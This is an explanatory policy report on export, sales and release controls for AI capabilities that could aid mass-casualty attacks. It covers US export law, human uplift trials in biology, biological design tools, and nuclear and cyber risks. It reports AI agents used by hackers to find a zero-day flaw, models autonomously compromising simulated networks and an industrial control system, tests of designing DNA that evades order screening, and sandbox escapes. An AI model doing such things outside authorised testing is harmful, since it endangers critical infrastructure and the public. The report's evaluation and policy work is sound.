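# Restricting the Sale and Export of AI Capabilities with Mass-Casualty Potential

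## What is being restricted, and how do export and sales controls work?

Export and sales controls limit who may obtain products that most people use productively but a few could use to cause serious harm. Governments have applied them for decades to machine tools, chemicals, encryption software and missile parts. Governments and AI developers now apply similar limits to AI systems because a few of their capabilities might help someone kill or injure very many people.

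In April 2026 a security company, Aisle, used an AI analyser to check OpenEMR, a patient-records program that more than 100,000 healthcare providers use. The analyser found 39 problems, according to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*, and some of them would have let an intruder read and alter patients' records. AISLE (2026) announced that it was working with OpenEMR on the repairs. But OpenEMR's source code is public, so an attacker with a comparable tool could have found the same problems and kept them secret. Something similar happened seven months later, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) working for suspected China-linked hackers found an unknown flaw in medical-imaging software. They used it to take full control of a server at a university, not a hospital, as The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day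 in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported.

Finding the flaw is the same task for both parties. What differs is who asked, and what they did with the answer.

### Models, weights and access

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and some ordinary code that runs it. During training, the developer feeds in text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own machines, copy it and retrain it, including training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

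Most customers of the leading companies never receive the weights. They have hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The seller can then check accounts, keep logs, block some requests and cut a customer off. A developer can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer then permanently loses all of these controls, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

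A dual-use capability is something a model can do that helps with both legitimate work and weapons or attacks. It has mass-casualty potential if it could realistically contribute to killing or injuring very many people, whether by biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological means or by attacks on vital infrastructure. Shutting down all the hospitals in a region might qualify, while stealing patient records falls well short. American law defines dual use more broadly. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 includes anything with civilian uses that also has military, terrorist, mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses.

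This body of law is hard to apply to AI because it was developed for items, such as a pump, a drawing or a piece of code, and a capability is not an item. A model uses the same weights to find software flaws and to draft letters, so a rule must either cover the whole model or find some way to separate out one function.

### An export control, step by step

In the United States, the Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses commercial goods that someone could turn into weapons. The bureau's role matters most here. *Steps for Using the EAR*, its guide to the Export Administration Regulations, bases an exporter's duties on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

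One controlled item is the gravimeter, an instrument that measures small differences in gravity. Geologists use it to look for oil, and a good gravity map also helps to guide missiles. It is listed under entry 6A007 of the Commerce Control List and controlled for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Exporters classify their own items. They may ask the Bureau for a ruling, which it must give, but an honest mistake does not excuse a missing licence. An item that falls under the regulations but has no entry of its own goes into a residual class called EAR99. A new item can also be placed in a temporary series of entries while officials decide how to classify it.

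Classification is the hardest step to apply to AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that a trained model may count as either "software" or "technology". If no control list names it, software is controlled only if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, and technology only if it is required for such an item to achieve its controlled performance. A model trained on one arms maker's own data might meet those tests. A general-purpose model usually will not, however capable it is, because its developer did not design it for any particular purpose.

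The exporter next checks the destination on a chart of countries and reasons for control. An X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for one of the listed exceptions. A gravimeter may therefore need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

The remaining questions, about the end user and the end use, apply to everything under the regulations, including EAR99 goods. No one may deal with a person whom the Bureau has denied export privileges, and the Bureau rarely grants exceptions. Sales for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme need a licence even when the item is on no list; Brockmann calls such rules catch-all controls. These controls are the most natural fit for AI in existing law, but they depend heavily on what the seller knows. Under the Bureau's guidance, a seller may take the customer's word unless there are "red flags",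 in which case the seller must ask questions. Sellers may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. The Bureau's examples of red flags include an order that does not suit the buyer's business and a buyer who declines installation. Sellers see fewer such signs when the customer is a stranger with a web account and a credit card.

An exporter that needs a licence and qualifies for no exception must apply to the Bureau. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that the Bureau has nine days for its initial review. Other agencies (the departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to the congressional auditor GAO) then have 30 days to recommend an answer. Disagreements go to one committee and then to a second, and the Bureau must resolve the case or send it to the president within 90 days.

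Licensing takes longer than the timetable suggests, and sources disagree about how serious the delay is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days in 2025, across roughly 30,500 applications, and calls that expeditious. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites the same figure as evidence of breakdown, since the 2023 average was 38 days, and adds that some routine applications have sat indefinitely. A 62-day average could reflect quick handling of most applications and very long delays for others. For most exporters, a licence requirement has meant delay and paperwork more than refusal. In fiscal 2023 the Bureau denied 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Marine Link, although companies that expect a refusal may never apply.

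A licence usually carries conditions, and breaking them is an offence in itself. Exporters must keep records for five years. The Bureau also checks how exported goods are used. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after the goods had arrived. An inspector can check whether a gravimeter is in the laboratory where it belongs, but model weights travel as data. Brockmann points out that authorities see such transfers much less easily and must rely on audits and digital forensics instead.

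Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page also lists civil fines, as of 2025, of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the loss of export privileges. Doubling the transaction value makes the fines large for big hardware deals. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. Twice the price of a monthly AI subscription is negligible, so deterrence in such a case would depend on the fixed sum. One US official has already said that these fines are too small to deter violations, and Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* compares them with a maximum of $1.2 million per violation for military exports.

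### Exports that never leave, and publications that escape

If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer in its own office who is a citizen of another country, American rules treat this as an export to that country, called a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the country is determined by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material there. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and certain protected persons, such as refugees. It covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run.

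Each application names one person and includes a passport, a résumé and a plan for keeping the licensed material from unlicensed foreign colleagues. If the Bureau approves, the employer reports every year on the person's immigration and job status, and the employee agrees in writing not to share the material. This matters to AI developers because the rule would apply to their own research staff if a government treated weights as controlled technology. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raised the same worry about universities, which might need licences before foreign students could work with models or chips.

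Under the American rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the export regulations once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists similar exclusions for fundamental research, ordinary university courses and published patents. The reasoning is practical as well as liberal, since requiring a licence for something that any foreigner can download would achieve little.

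Because the controls generally exclude published files, a company that needs a licence to send a file to one foreign customer may need none to release it to the whole world. The American Action Forum cites a Reuters report that Chinese institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta had released openly. The exclusion is a policy choice, however, and lawmakers have made two exceptions to it in the same section, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can turn directly into a gun.

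### Export, sale and release

Three different limits are therefore available, and people often call all of them "export controls".

| Limit | What it settles | Whom it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Who abroad may have the capability | Foreign buyers, and some foreign nationals at home | Domestic buyers, and foreigners who buy through a front |
| Domestic sale | Who at home may buy it | Customers who fail a check | Stolen accounts or weights, and rival sellers with no checks |
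| Release | Whether anyone may publish it | Everyone who would have downloaded it | Paying customers of the hosted version |

An export rule does nothing about an attacker who is already inside the country. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to look for security holes. In six hours he found a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use, and he reported it. If he had wanted to exploit the flaw, and he and both models were in the United States, none of the licensing steps would have begun, because nothing would have left the country and no foreign national would have received anything. American rules also restrict US persons from supporting weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes in any way, including through financing and freight, even when nothing is exported.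 This restriction covers an accomplice but does not require a seller to vet its domestic customers.

So far, developers have mostly done this kind of vetting on their own initiative. When Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, it first gave access to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Their version lacked the usual safeguards against hacking requests, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait for the model (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). The industry's term for selling a stronger or less filtered version only to approved customers is "trusted access". There was a case for giving defenders a head start, because Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in hospital software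 used around the world (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*).

### Rival states, and everybody else

Export and sales limits on AI capabilities have two aims: to keep a capability from rival states, and to keep it from terrorists and criminals. Arguments about these limits go wrong most often by confusing the two. Cremean traces both aims through American export law, which first focused on the spread of weapons and has turned increasingly toward competition with China.

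Export limits suit the first aim reasonably well. A rival state is abroad, it has larger companies and institutes that a government can list by name, and it generally wants a capability at scale and for years. Some exports still get past these controls. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, and a file of weights is much easier to move than a server. A capable state may also build its own equivalent, in which case the control only delays it.

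A terrorist or criminal may live in the developer's own country, hold a nationality that export rules allow, and need the capability only once, so nationality does little to identify such a person. The suitable controls are checks on buyers, both at home and abroad, and limits on release, because developers can't check who uses a model once it is published. Limits on release also serve the first aim, but they burden honest users the most, because those users lose the ability to run and study the model themselves.

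The two aims can also conflict. A strict export rule directed at a rival state may shut out a hospital in a third country that runs the same vulnerable software as everyone else, making it an easier target for criminals. The line between state and criminal attacks can also be blurred, as in the November attack, when hackers whom investigators linked to a state broke into a university.

### What a complete scheme has to decide

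Any scheme must first specify what it restricts. This could be the model's weights, hosted access, one function such as finding software flaws, or only the version with its safeguards removed. Export regulators have much more experience controlling things that resemble a file of weights than controlling a service that a foreigner can use without the file leaving the country.

The restriction then needs a threshold, the measured point at which it applies to a model or feature. Accuracy is enough to set the threshold for a gravimeter. A model's threshold depends on uplift, which is far harder to quantify. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when using the model instead of the best available alternative.

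Ordinary export controls let a seller deal with anyone not excluded by a list or chart, as long as nothing about the sale looks suspicious. Under trusted access, sellers instead refuse everyone who has not passed a check. This is safer but slower, and it requires sellers to judge people they have never met.

Either the developer or the government can decide who gets access. Google chose which defenders could use its model, while the US government took that decision for two of Anthropic's Claude models by imposing a licence requirement in June 2026. A developer knows its model and can act within days, but it earns money from approving customers. Officials have no such financial stake, but politics influences them: the Bureau reports that it granted 16 new licences for companies on its restricted-party list in the last three quarters of 2025, after the previous administration had granted more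 than 2,100. The Commerce Department is also short of staff, having lost roughly a fifth of its workforce, according to the Senate letter.

Finally, a restriction on a capability matters only during the catch-up lag, the time between a restricted model reaching the capability and an unrestricted model matching it. If the lag is six months, a foreign hospital that waits the average two months for its licence loses a third of its head start on the attackers.

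## Which AI capabilities could help cause mass casualties?

An attacker who wants to kill many people has to choose a method, obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it. Written advice helps most with choosing a method and planning. How much a model helps therefore depends on what the attacker lacks. It might help a trained chemist without a plan a good deal, but it helps little if the attacker already has a plan and needs a laboratory.

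| Capability | What it might make easier | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| General models advising on biological weapons | Planning, and working out why an experiment failed | Getting the starting material, laboratory skill, producing enough, spreading it |
| General models advising on chemical weapons | Planning, and comparing production methods | Buying ingredients that governments watch, surviving the work, dispersing the product |
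| Specialised biological design tools | Proposing altered proteins and other biological sequences | Making the design and finding out whether it works |
| Nuclear assistance | Understanding the physics and engineering | Obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Radiological assistance | Planning | Obtaining and handling a strong radioactive source |
| Cyber capabilities | Finding flaws and combining them into a break-in | Active defenders, manual controls, physical safety equipment |

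### Floor and ceiling

An AI capability can raise the floor, by letting more people do something that used to require training, or raise the ceiling, by letting experts do something more harmful than they could before. Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar distinction. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests published at release, describes a "CB-1" model as one that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. A regulator would still have to turn these descriptions into an enforceable threshold.

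AI that gives novices basic skills creates many possible attackers whom nobody can name in advance. The natural restriction is to block everyone by default and exempt professionals. Exempting a working virologist adds little risk, because they already have the basic skills. Anthropic took this approach when it launched Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model at the time, with almost all biology questions blocked. Vetted customers can get the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos.

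If AI increases the most harm that skilled people can cause, exemptions from sales restrictions become dangerous. The people who could do the most harm are qualified scientists with legitimate employers, who would pass many identity checks. Sellers therefore have to examine the customer's institution and purpose, and continue monitoring after approval. Export rules also help more when the experts work for a foreign state.

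*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. That description is more cautious than the headline. According to *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the company said the misuse "could have supported" biological weapons, which leaves open what the users intended. Such uncertainty is typical of the field because, as Anthropic has pointed out, a sophisticated user can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

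### What novices gain on paper

The early controlled studies found that AI gave people very little extra help. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, studied how well 36 experts, students and novices could plan a biological attack, with a language model or with the internet alone. Planners did slightly worse with one model and slightly better with another, and neither difference was statistically significant. RAND used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

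OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but again the gains were not statistically significant. A null result for GPT-4 is no reason to be reassured about models on sale in December 2026, and there have since been further signs that experts gain more than beginners.

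Scores on written tests then rose quickly. In 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Experts average 22% on Anthropic's version of the test, while Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, so the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

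The test also isn't an uplift study, because nobody performs a task with the model's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and that a score reflects relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The Beam developers ran only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, so their results can't be compared with Anthropic's.

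Anthropic came closer to measuring uplift with its 2025 bioweapons-acquisition trial. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

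The groups were so small that one or two gifted planners could move the average, and nobody had to make a plan work. In March 2025, Anthropic had said that its model helped novices a little in such exercises, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. When it released Claude Opus 4 later that year, Anthropic could no longer rule out, based on this trial and several other tests, the degree of help for which its policy requires stricter protections. According to the summary of the Opus 4 *System card*, it released the model under those protections.

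The clearest effect on computer-based tasks comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

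This result weakens the argument that models add nothing because the information is already public. The control group had the public information and plenty of time to search it, and did far worse. A large part of the work is finding the right page and knowing that it is the right one. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the participants were not getting everything the models could offer.

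All of these tasks took place on a computer, however, and a weapon does not.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an eight-week experiment that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They tried to produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease.

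Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to tell much about whether the models helped. The confidence interval for the ratio of success between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters as with models more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

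The results for individual tasks and steps are more informative. In the cell-culture task, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner, and it had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

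Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less trust than the planned one. The estimate is still the best available for hands-on uplift, and it is much smaller than the fourfold gain on written tasks.

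The trial probably understates what the models of late 2026 could add, because its participants used models that are now more than a year old. They had o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and related models, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. The design also biases the result in the opposite direction, because participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

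### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

Sceptics attribute the gap between results on paper and results in the laboratory to tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by practising and watching others and can't easily write down. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers some support for this view. The cult had money, trained scientists and its own production site, but its biological attacks failed, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people, far fewer than it might have.

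Some results of the laboratory trial fit this account. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show how a healthy cell culture looks. Participants with access to models thought less of them by week eight than in week two. Those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

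Tacit knowledge explains other results poorly. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which was expected to be the clearest example of tacit knowledge because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor. The models helped least with molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, partly because they recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Those mistakes involve explicit knowledge, and a better model can avoid them. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and everyone had just four hours of training in how to use a model. A more practised group might have got more out of the same models.

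Automation could also reduce the amount of laboratory work that people have to do by hand. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out contamination, faulty equipment and most of what else goes wrong at a bench, so the test isn't yet strong evidence of what the model could do in a real laboratory. But a developer that tests for this ability evidently doesn't regard the need for hands-on skill as a permanent barrier.

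The need for tacit knowledge slows novices down, but more at some steps than at others. The trial found it to be a weak barrier where people expected a strong one, so sceptics are wrong to treat it as fixed and equally protective at every step. It is also a much weaker barrier to people who already have that knowledge.

### What experts gain

Anthropic ran a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Participants with access to AI models scored an average of 0.64 on protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged no plan fully viable. This is stronger evidence of uplift than anything in the 2024 studies, although the trial assessed only written protocols.

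In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A company has little commercial reason to say this about its own product, so the statement deserves some weight.

In September, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. These ratings are subjective, and the chemists' scores suggest how widely they can vary.

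A defensive exercise in the same system card may be more informative about scarce expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with a language-model expert and given 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams is a very small sample, but if a generalist with a model can pass for a specialist when planning to defend crops, the same is probably sometimes true when planning an attack.

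According to Anthropic, poor judgment keeps Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures, overstated the merits of its designs and rarely came up with anything new. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. This would help explain why experts seem to gain more than novices from the same model.

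The newest models have improved in small steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. In November, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 had produced work that would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results and accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model stays below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed that conclusion, and he doubts that the method would catch a real jump in capability in advance. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive human exercises.

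An outside test of OpenAI's rival model supports the same conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in capability. SecureBio used its own benchmarks and had access to a version without biological safeguards, so refusals can't explain the result.

The evidence suggests that current models can usefully assist a capable weapons team but cannot yet replace its best people. The evidence that they can help novices is weaker. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, but says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether they do.

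### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from protein structures or genetic sequences, while chatbots learn mainly from text. Such a tool may predict a molecule's shape or propose a sequence with a desired property. Researchers use these tools to look for vaccines, enzymes and gene therapies. The worry is that someone could use them to give a toxin or virus a property it lacks in nature.

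AI tools that design biological sequences mainly increase what experts can do. An expert team could use a proposed sequence to skip many failed attempts, but a novice can do nothing with it. The team still has to make and test the design, because a prediction about a molecule may be wrong and a living virus has to do many things at once. Good data about the most dangerous properties are also scarce.

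The human trials above did not test these tools separately, so there is no uplift figure for them. The nearest evidence comes from general models doing similar work. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 a sequence-design problem on which Dyno had already tested 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. They also compared the model with specialised protein models at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. Turner reports that a related OpenAI test scores whether GPT-6.2 can invent new prediction methods for problems such as protein stability and how viruses infect bacteria.

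These tests matter because general models and design tools are merging. Once a general model can do a design tool's job, or operate the tool for its user, people who could never have run the tool themselves can ask for the result in plain English. A capability that had helped only experts would then start to help novices too.

Another of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a good computer score means the design would work biologically.

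Restricting access to a chatbot does not restrict access to separate design tools, many of which academic groups have published openly. Safeguards for these open tools have to be applied before release, for example by leaving dangerous data out of the training set.

### Nuclear and radiological assistance

Nuclear weapons have by far the highest potential death toll of anything in the table, but AI advice probably changes the likelihood of a nuclear attack least. The main obstacle is obtaining fissile material, because enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large industrial plants, years of work and equipment that export authorities already monitor. A small group could not overcome this obstacle with any explanation of the physics. A state programme that has the plants and engineers could use a model to speed up calculations, materials research or software, which would expand the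 nuclear capabilities of a handful of governments.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This material is easier to find than the material for a nuclear weapon, since hospitals and industry use it, but a strong source is dangerous to anyone who steals it. Radiological weapons are a borderline case of mass-casualty weapons because an attack would more likely cause panic, evacuation and an expensive clean-up than a large number of deaths.

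Developers publish much less about radiological and nuclear risks than about biological ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has less than a page on them and about twelve pages on biological evaluations. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because publishing a test of weapons knowledge could reveal sensitive information. With so little published, outsiders have almost no evidence for judging a nuclear restriction, and the case for one depends more on how bad the outcome would be than on any measured uplift.

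### Cyber capabilities

In cyberattacks, the model can do the work itself. The work requires no physical materials or manual skill, so the obstacles that protect against biological weapons mostly don't apply.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

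A month later, a newer version did so in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower is more relevant to mass casualties because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs physical machinery.

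In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though this could be a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Later models have stronger cyber capabilities. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview, but in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest cyber model up to then. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved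 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

OpenAI has reached a similar level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's own scale.

These capabilities help both novices and experts. For example, a reporter who didn't know how to code used them to find a serious flaw. Skilled intruders can work faster and attack many targets at once.

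It is harder to say whether any of this could kill very many people. An attacker would have to break in, reach the computers that control a physical process, get past the operators and safety equipment, and keep the system down long enough for people to die. AISI's results are good evidence that AI can break in, at least against weak defences, and Cooling Tower is some evidence that it can reach the controls. But the corporate network in the April test had no active defenders or security monitoring, and a simulation can't show whether a real plant's staff would switch to manual operation or whether a relief valve would still open.

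Past cyberattacks suggest that the later stages are the hard ones. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but the operators restored it within hours. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted thousands of appointments and procedures. One affected hospital trust later said that the resulting delay to a test had contributed to a patient's death. This harm was serious but several orders of magnitude smaller than that of a pandemic.

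Cyberattacks could cause mass casualties if they disabled essential services at many sites for weeks. Many hospitals run the same software, and many utilities buy the same control equipment, so one unknown flaw could expose all of them. Human attackers rarely have the staff to attack hundreds of sites at once, but AI agents could remove that limit. A regional blackout lasting several weeks in winter would stop heating, water pumps and medical equipment, and could kill thousands of people. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack, but if a lack of staff limited past attacks, they are a poor guide to what attackers could do with AI agents.

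The evidence supports a narrow category that would include the ability to disrupt power, water or hospital systems across a region despite working defences. Finding software flaws is a step towards such an attack, but that ability would fall outside the category because defenders need it to repair those systems first. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction with Fable 5.1, which lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code but has safeguards that are meant to stop anyone from using it to compromise critical public infrastructure.

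## Where could the threshold be set?

An official can't measure whether an AI system is "able to disrupt power, water or hospital systems across a region." Missile controls are easier to apply because they are based on range and payload. James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write durable thresholds of that kind. Governments and developers have set or proposed thresholds anyway, using five different measures.

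| What the line measures | Who can measure it, and when | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer or its cloud supplier, before training begins | Small specialised models stay below it |
| Scores on capability tests | The developer or an outside tester, once a trained model exists | Models learn the test, or all of them pass it |
| Uplift in human trials | Researchers with many volunteers, over weeks or months | Trials are too small, and the comparison keeps moving |
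| Residual risk after safeguards | The developer and hired attackers, just before launch and from then on | A single new bypass can undo the estimate |
| Prohibited functions | Officials or developers write the list in advance, and sellers apply it to each request | Nobody lists a danger that nobody expected |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The developer knows both numbers before it pays for the computer time, so a government can apply a compute threshold before the model exists.

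President Biden's executive order of October 2023 based its thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government if training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that a general threshold misses these models because they learn a narrower subject from narrower data, and so can become highly capable with far less computing. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with seven billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations.

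Crossing either figure triggered a duty to report but did not block a sale. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the biological figure lapsed with it. The general figure, 10^26 operations, has lasted longer. A late Biden administration rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the new administration abandoned it in May 2025. California then used the same figure in a 2025 law to define "frontier" models.

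Compute is the easiest of the five things to measure, but Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, points out that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, and it misses dangerous models as better training methods let developers build them with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's own count will include almost none of the compute that made it capable.

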